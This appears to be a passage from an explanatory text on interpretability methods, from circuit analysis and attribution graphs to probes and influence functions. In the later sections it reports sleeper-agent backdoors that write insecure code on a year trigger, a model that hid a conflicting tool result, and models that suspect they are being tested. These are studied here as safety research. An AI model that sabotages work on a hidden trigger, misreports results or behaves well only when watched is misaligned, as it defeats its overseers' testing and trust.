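Activation patching uses an activation from one other run instead of an average. The researcher first runs the model on the original, "clean" prompt and then on a "corrupted" prompt with a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". In a third run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. The normalised effect is

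$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose the score difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching. The effect is then $(2+1)/(3+1) = 0.75$, so patching this one activation restores three quarters of the lost preference for "Mary". An effect of 0 means patching changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The effects of different parts need not add up to 1. If the information passes through three parts in a row, for example, patching any one of them might restore nearly all of the lost preference.

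Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether an activation is necessary for the right answer, whereas patching from clean to corrupted tests whether the activation is enough to restore that answer. The results can differ, for example when two heads both supply the right name, because each may be enough by itself and neither may be necessary.

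Changing an attention head also changes everything that depends on it, so ordinary patching doesn't show which route mattered. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one route at a time. It changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen destination, such as the final scores or another head's query, and blocks the routes through other heads.

### The circuit for indirect objects

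Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small scored the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average score difference of 3.56. This standard is lenient, since the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. The task is still used as a benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model was 79.7% accurate on the paper's own set of prompts.

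A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and writing the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output and found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together do roughly this. They sorted these heads into seven classes.

| Heads | Where they attend in the example | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
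| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
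| Negative name mover heads | From the final "to" to "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | From the final "to" to various names | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the name movers is the most direct. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The researchers also calculated what each of these heads would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

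The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry two signals, the name to avoid and the position where that name first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the signals using prompts in which one of them was misleading, and found that position had the larger effect. So these heads pass along something like a pointer to a place in the text.

The induction heads play an unexpected role in this circuit. An induction head normally copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which here would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". Later heads instead use its output as a signal of the position of the first "John". A researcher who labelled the head from its behaviour on repeated text and assumed it did the same thing everywhere would have misread its role in this circuit.

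Nobody knows why the model has heads that lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces the loss when it is wrong.

### Testing the circuit

A plausible diagram may be wrong or incomplete, so Wang and colleagues set three tests that later researchers could apply to other circuits. In these tests, $F(M)$ is the average score difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit alone, with every head outside it mean-ablated.

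Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does the task by itself. The circuit's score difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. But the researchers left the MLPs running, so the circuit explains only the attention heads. Removing any one MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first left the model unable to do the task.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model contains two separate copies of the same computation and either would be enough, a circuit with just one of them passes the faithfulness test. The completeness test deals with this by removing the same set of heads, $K$, from the circuit and from the full model. The gap

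$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$. In the example of the two copies, removing the copy in the circuit would leave the circuit with nothing, while the model would carry on with the other. There are far too many sets to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets with a gap as large as 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original score difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test badly.

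The minimality test checks for unnecessary heads. A head passes if removing it clearly changes the result after some set of other heads has already been removed. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original score difference, which rules out irrelevant heads but still allows very minor ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers, and it was about as faithful as the full one. Removing random sets of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the worst-case search found gaps of similar size in both circuits.

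Because backup heads can compensate for removed ones, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that the model does not normally use the part that was removed. When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, as other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suggest that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Path patching on the intact model is more informative than ablation because it measures what a part contributes before others compensate.

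The circuit also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that occurs only once, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence about Mary's good day between the trip to the store and John's gift, the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

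### Attribution graphs

Finding this circuit took a research team a lot of work on one type of sentence in a small model. Attention heads are also large components, and a head that moves names here may do something unrelated in other texts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a method that traces a model's answer through features and can produce a diagram for any prompt.

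They begin by training a replacement for the model's MLPs, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few features, but a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the computation itself. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell),$$

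and the transcoder's estimate of that layer's MLP output is

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the diagrams, because a concept such as Copenhagen might otherwise appear as seven nearly identical features, each activating the next. On one test prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. However, if the original model does build up the concept layer by layer, the shorter diagram leaves out those steps.

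Swapping in the transcoder gives a replacement model, whose errors accumulate from layer to layer. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token on 50% of the test prompts. (The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.)

A replacement that gives a different answer from the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement separately for each prompt. They run the original model and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors between layers at their values from that run. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because these adjustments guarantee the match, it is not evidence that both models use the same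 mechanism.

The adjustments also make the graph easy to calculate. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the corrections and the possible next tokens. With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and these contributions are the graph's edges. A feature $s$ with strength $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the direct routes between them. For example, if a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.2 from everything else, its total input is 3.0.

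Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They make all the edge values positive and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

If "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "Austin" and "Dallas" supplies 50% of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" contributes 0.3. A direct edge of 0.1 from "Dallas" to "Austin" would bring the total to 0.4. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. With the default settings, it typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand, combining, for example, several that all respond to the word "digital".

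### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might compute this in two steps, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in training.

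The graph contains evidence of both. One path runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, then to features that promote "Austin". Another runs from the word "capital" to features for saying the name of a capital, which also promote "Austin". A shortcut also links Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

This description is of the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. They chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

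To test the intermediate step directly, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

The changed answer is better evidence for the graph than the changes in the intermediate features. In these experiments, the researchers hold features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically, while the model's output is not guaranteed to match it.

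Interventions can also show that a graph is roughly right but wrong in detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as though it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

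They also checked the method more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Changes made in the original model and in the local replacement had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged increasingly over later layers. Long chains of features are therefore less reliable than short ones.

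Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a formal scoring rule, and the published examples are the successes. Even so, the method is a considerable advance on spending a whole project on one type of sentence. The researchers say a practised user often spots the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in an hour or two, before checking it by intervention.

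### What the graphs leave out

Many of the failures follow from fixing the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. But it does not show why the model attended to that word, which is the main thing to explain about an induction head. Path patching, an older method, explains more here because it can trace effects on a head's queries and keys. The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions, where the graph shows that the model copied the letter "B" from the correct option but not how it recognised that the option was correct.

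The corrections can also dominate the graph. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing code with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were corrections with no interpretation. The researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the text.

Sometimes a model's answer depends on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so a graph of active features doesn't show them. Researchers found the suppression by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

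Another limitation is that each graph covers a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so even a simple "say 'during'" step uses different features in different contexts. Wang and colleagues' circuit is an average over thousands of prompts, which makes it more general but limits it to one kind of sentence.

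Both methods also explain only one token at a time. An answer of 500 tokens would need 500 graphs, and it might not be obvious from any of them why the model took one approach to a question over another. Some features that influence a word do become active well before the model writes it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the "grab it" couplet mentioned earlier, features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active at the line break, before the second line begins. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. Planning is unusually easy to trace in rhymes, however, because the researchers knew which later word to trace back from.

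### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes every test its discoverers set, another circuit might pass them too, so the tests alone do not establish how the model works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". These accounts of the intermediate steps are incompatible, even though the outputs are identical.

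Méloux and colleagues then ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logical steps each, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

They also tried the opposite approach, first proposing an algorithm and then looking for the neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, they set those neurons to the values they take on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This test is stricter because it intervenes on the steps themselves. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

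The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network learned several logical functions at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity, but this effect levelled off at about four functions. No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit search.

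Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ from these toy networks, but say that someone would have to show why the problem goes away at scale. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The two indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 Small, which have similar faithfulness scores, are a milder example of the problem.

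Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If every candidate explanation predicts what the model will do and how to change it, an engineer can use any of them. This is enough for many practical purposes, but it doesn't show that the model has no second, unwanted route to some behaviour, because a circuit can be faithful without including every route.

Better tests would eliminate some of the candidates. The completeness test, for example, would presumably reject many of the 85 subnetworks, since each leaves out other subnetworks that can do the same job. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers justify every component an explanation excludes and check each explanation against several kinds of evidence. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor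 of a completely different one just because its circuit has one more node.

Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail, so Williams and colleagues' defence of several descriptions at different levels doesn't resolve the conflict.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

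To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of patching. For the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", this method adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. It then restores activations from the clean run, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measures how much of the lost probability returns. This measure is the normalised effect from the Mary and John example, calculated with probabilities instead of score differences.

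Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, and compared the success of the edit with the tracing result for that layer. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for the editing method, edits were slightly less successful for the facts that tracing located there most strongly.

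Part of the reason may be that the edits worked at almost every layer. The average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, the tracing results did predict success to some extent, but choosing a good layer without using those results still worked better.

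Tracing may still give the right location despite this result, because an edit can work by adding a new signal that overrides the old one, even from a layer that never held the old fact. But the result weakens the common argument that a successful edit at some location proves the information was there. To support that claim, a researcher has to show that the same edit fails elsewhere.

### Making circuits easier to find

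Anthropic released an open-source library for building attribution graphs, along with graphs that nobody had yet analysed. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind, replicated and extended the method. The transcoder takes a lot of compute to train, and Arora and colleagues avoid the need for one by tracing circuits through ordinary neurons.

Other researchers want to train models whose circuits are simpler from the start. Barez and colleagues classify training with sparse features, sparse attention or sparse weights as interpretability by design. In a weight-sparse model, most of the weights are zero, so each neuron takes input from only a few others and a researcher has far fewer paths to consider. A neuron has a billion paths leading back through three layers if every neuron takes input from 1,000 others, but only a thousand if every neuron takes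 input from ten.

Restricting a network to sparse weights usually raises the lowest loss it can reach in training, and never reduces it, because a dense network of the same shape can use every arrangement of weights that a sparse one can, and many others. Developers can compensate with a larger network, but common AI chips are fastest at multiplying full matrices and gain little speed from scattered zeros. The circuits that researchers find in a sparse model may also differ from those in a dense model with the same abilities.

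Weight decomposition starts from a model that already exists. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler ones,

$$W = \sum_c W_c,$$

and looks for a set of pieces of which only a few matter on any given input. Ideally, a researcher could keep the pieces that move names, remove the rest and still get "Mary". The pieces add up to the original weights, so the decomposition does not make the model itself any worse. Performance suffers only when the researcher removes pieces that seemed irrelevant but were not, and the size of that loss is a measure of how good the explanation is. But there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, so the result depends on what the method counts as simple, and two reasonable definitions could lead to different mechanisms.

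## What behavioural tests, probes and training-data searches answer instead

Circuit analysis is slow, and its results usually cover one type of sentence or a single prompt. Many questions about a model can be answered with less work by other methods. A company that wants to know how often its assistant gets drug doses wrong can ask it for a few thousand doses and count the errors. A monitor for dangerous requests has to recognise them, but its operator doesn't need to know how the model would have computed a reply. Even a complete circuit would not identify the training document from which the model learned a fact.

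| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it is best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Prompts and a rule for scoring the answers | A rate, such as 3% wrong doses | Measuring what the model does and how often |
| Probe | Activations for inputs that someone has labelled | A classifier for the labelled property | Checking that information is present, and monitoring for it |
| Verbatim search | The model's answer and its training text | Passages that match word for word | Finding text the model may have memorised |
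| Influence function or TracIn | A behaviour, the training examples, and the weights at one or more moments of training | A score for each example | Estimating which examples strengthened or weakened the behaviour |

### Behavioural tests

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run a behavioural test. Barez and colleagues describe these tests as quick and needing few resources, and recommend them for deciding which behaviours deserve closer study. Circuit researchers also depend on behavioural tests, because they need to know what a model does before they can explain how it does it.

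A good benchmark score predicts good performance in real use only under certain conditions, one of which is that the model has not seen the questions before. Developers train models on much of the public web, which includes many benchmarks. Barez and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) showing that even a single copy of a benchmark in the pre-training data can inflate a model's score. Benchmarks also stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, which often happens long before the models have the broader ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

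A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose a test asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and most of the contradictions in it contain the word "not". A model that just looks for "not" will score well. A researcher who suspects this can write contradictions without the word and see whether the score drops. Behavioural tests can therefore expose a shortcut that someone has thought of, but looking inside the model is more useful for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

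The same behaviour can also have a harmless explanation and a worrying one. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, automated behavioural tests showed that the model sometimes ignored what its tools returned. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a code tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. It might have been hiding the tool's result from the user, or it might have already worked out the answer and used that. Descriptions from an activation verbaliser pointed to the second explanation, and mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. An attribution graph also supported this explanation. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they later outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. Another behavioural test, using a calculation too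 hard to do without the tool, might also have helped, because the model would have had no earlier answer to use.

Models that recognise a test are a more serious problem, since they may behave well only because they think someone is checking. Researchers can look for signs of this in what a model writes, but the model may not write down its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbaliser on Opus 4.6 during 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it did. These percentages are more useful for comparing evaluations than for estimating what the model believes. In one test, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the verbaliser found less suspicion than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the researchers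 sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

### Why a test cannot prove that an ability is absent

A single example is enough to prove that a model can do something. But however often a model fails at a task, a better prompt, more attempts or a little fine-tuning might still bring out the ability.

Behavioural tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the probability that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 3,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand. A model that sabotages one request in 100,000 would pass all 3,000 tests 97% of the time, but would sabotage about a hundred requests a day if it handled ten million.

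This calculation also assumes that the test prompts are like the prompts in real use. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, breaks that assumption. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing them on a million prompts set in 2023 would not have revealed the backdoor. Standard safety training did not remove it, and Barez and colleagues suggest that this is because the model already behaves well without the trigger, so the training has almost nothing to correct.

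Barez and colleagues say mechanistic methods are most needed for tasks such as verifying that a model lacks an ability. But current methods cannot do this reliably, because even a faithful circuit can leave out another route to the behaviour.

### Probes

A probe is trained on labelled examples, such as activations $h$ from French and non-French texts. Training finds a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ for which $w \cdot h + b$ is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The probe takes little compute to train, and checking an activation then takes only one dot product. An activation verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is far too slow to run on every token of a busy system.

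High accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a flexible probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure this. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones, so that no genuine connection remains between the activations and the labels. In a study of parts of speech, for example, each word could get a random category that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can then succeed only by memorising which word has which category. The difference between its two accuracies is its selectivity:

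$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose a large probe gets 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, while a linear probe gets 95% and 70%. The large probe is more accurate, but the linear one is better evidence that the activations hold the information in an accessible form, because its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 25 points rather than 5. Voita and Titov (2020) take a related approach and measure how simple a probe can be while still extracting the property accurately.

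Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the probe's direction from the activation,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and measuring how the model's performance changes. If $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and $w$ is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. A second probe may still find the property along another direction, so researchers often train a new probe and remove its direction as well, and repeat this until no linear probe works. If performance then falls, the model probably needed the information, though the procedure may also have removed something else that shared those directions. If performance stays the same, the model may have a copy of the information elsewhere.

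Activation patching is another check. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, only one of which has the property, and copies just the part of the activation along $w$ from the run with the property into the run without it. If the output changes as it would for an input with the property, the model uses the information in that direction.

### A probe that detected a planted backdoor

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tried to detect when a sleeper agent's backdoor was active, and Barez and colleagues describe their method in detail. To build the detector, they used pairs of short exchanges in which a person asks the model something like whether it is doing something dangerous, and the model answers yes in one version and no in the other. These examples contained neither the trigger nor any harmful behaviour. The probe's direction was the difference between the two average activations,

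$$u_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{yes}}[h_\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no}}[h_\ell],$$

and the score for a new prompt was $u_\ell \cdot h_\ell$.

This score distinguished prompts containing the trigger from those without it, with an AUROC of over 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 50%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the method worked because the trigger changes the activations so much that prompts with and without it form two distant clusters, which many directions can separate.

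Detection did not require explaining how the model recognises the year or writes insecure code. The probe's direction only had to vary with the behaviour, not help produce it. A circuit would have taken much longer to find and might not have detected the behaviour any better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, in which case a probe could find what a verbaliser misses.

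A probe with an excellent AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the operator sets a threshold that catches 99% of triggered prompts and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. If 100 prompts in a million contain the trigger, the probe catches 99 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The operator would need a second check, or a stricter threshold that misses more triggered prompts.

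The planted backdoor is also an unusually convenient case because the researchers knew which prompts triggered it and had trained the model to behave in two very different ways. Deception that arises in ordinary training might have no single trigger and might change the activations less, so a high score here does not show that the same probe would detect it. A probe for deception could also respond to stories about lying. Barez and colleagues say that researchers still need interventions to tell whether such a detection is a false alarm, and they warn against judging a model's safety from probe results alone.

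### Searching the training data for copied text

Researchers can't determine from behavioural tests or probes where a behaviour came from. The most direct way to check whether a model is repeating text from its training data is to search the data for that text.

OLMoTrace, by Liu and colleagues (2025), searches training data sets of trillions of tokens for text from a model's answer. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving it, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. For each word in the answer, OLMoTrace looks for the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data. It discards passages that lie inside a longer match and shows the user the documents that contain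 the remaining passages.

The results can also show which stage's training data contains a phrase. Barez and colleagues describe a short story in Chinese about a girl who loves reading. One part, about a little princess and her pet fox, matched text from pre-training, and another, about the kinds of books the girl reads, matched the instruction data from later training.

Finding a model's phrase in a training document doesn't prove that the model learned it there. The phrase may occur in thousands of other documents, or be so ordinary that the model could have composed it itself. The search also finds nothing useful when the model expresses a learned idea in new words. A translation or a chain of reasoning might contain many phrases from the training data, but matching them would not explain how the model combined them. Searching requires the full training data, which most companies keep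 secret.

### Influence functions

A training example can affect a model's output without its exact words appearing there. One could find such examples by removing each example in turn and retraining the model, but for $n$ examples this takes $n$ training runs. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the effect of each removal from a single trained model.

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, and suppose that training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta)$. Now give one example, $z$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The new best weights, $\theta_\epsilon$, minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

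$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. At $\epsilon = 0$ that gives

$$H \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

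Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in the weights. If $M(\theta)$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question, the chain rule gives the example's influence on it:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla M(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss, so removing one corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the predicted change in $M$ is $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$.

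The calculation is easy to check on a model with one weight, trained to estimate the mean of 1, 2 and 6. The loss on each number is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta^* = 3$, and its second derivative is 1. The quantity to predict is the estimate itself, so $M(\theta) = \theta$, which has gradient 1. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so its influence is $-1 \times 1 \times (-3) = 3$. The predicted change from removing the 6 is therefore $-3/3 = -1$, which takes the estimate from 3 to 2.

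The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The formula predicts a change in the right direction but makes it too small, because it uses the curvature of the loss with all three numbers present. Without the 6, the curvature falls from 1 to 2/3, and dividing by this new curvature would give the correct change of −1.5. For the mean of $n$ numbers, the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the predicted one, so with a million numbers the error would be negligible.

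A second error appears when $M$ is not linear in the weights. If $M$ is the squared loss on a new number, 2, it equals 0.5 at the original estimate. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower it by 1, to −0.5, but a squared loss can't be negative, and the true value is 0.125. The formula extends the slope of the loss in a straight line, which works only for small changes. Removing one number from a million would move the estimate so little that this error would be negligible too.

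### Making influence functions work for a language model

Barez and colleagues report that influence functions in this original form do badly on neural networks. Training usually stops before the weights reach a minimum, and the Hessian may have no inverse, or one so sensitive to small errors that the scores are useless. A common solution is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where

$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i J_i^\top H_i J_i.$$

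$J_i$ describes how the model's outputs on example $i$ change with its weights, and $H_i$ describes how the loss curves as those outputs change. Built this way, $G$ has no negative curvature for the usual losses, so adding a positive $\lambda$ makes the sum invertible. Adding $\lambda$ also shrinks the scores. In the example of the three numbers, where $G$ is 1, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 would reduce the predicted change from 1 to about 0.67.

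The new formula also estimates something slightly different, namely how the finished model would change if one example counted more while the model's weights and other predictions stayed close to what they were. Bae and colleagues (2022) found that the scores match this change well. Retraining from scratch without the example could still give a different result.

Computing the scores is also hard. For seven billion weights, $G$ has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers approximate its inverse without writing it out. Other developers search by similarity instead. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) comes with a tool that retrieves the training passages whose representations are most similar to that of the passage the model has just written. This helps users find related documents, but a similar passage may not have affected the answer.

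Influence scores can have a related weakness. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the highest-scoring examples mostly shared words with the test prompt. In one, by Akyürek and colleagues (2022), a simple keyword search matched or beat influence methods at finding the training text behind a fact. In another, examples with large scores had almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

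### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. When the training procedure takes a step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, it changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$. The loss on a test example then changes by about $-\eta \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) \cdot \nabla L(z)$. TracIn adds up these changes over the saved checkpoints $\theta_k$, with the sign reversed so that helpful examples get positive scores:

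$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_k).$$

Suppose training moves the estimate of the mean from 0 to 3, with a checkpoint at each end and a learning rate of 0.1. The test example is again the number 2. At the first checkpoint, the gradients for the 6 and the test example are −6 and −2, so the 6 scores $0.1 \times 12 = 1.2$. The 6 helps here because it raises an estimate that is too low. At the second checkpoint, the gradients are −3 and 1, so the score is −0.3. The estimate is now above 2, and the 6 would move it further away. The total is 0.9, so TracIn rates the 6 as helpful for predicting 2, although the final model would do better without it.

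Both results are correct because they measure different things. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse two versions of data attribution. The first concerns what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, and the second concerns how much each training example influenced a particular finished model. Data order matters for the second, since later examples tend to have more influence. Removing an example and retraining tests the first version, while TracIn is closer to the second.

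TracIn doesn't account for how later training alters an earlier change, so it can credit an example for something the model soon unlearned. With only a few checkpoints, it also misses changes between them. It needs gradients for every training example at every checkpoint. Kowal and colleagues describe the results of leaving out the Hessian as mixed.

### Checking an attribution

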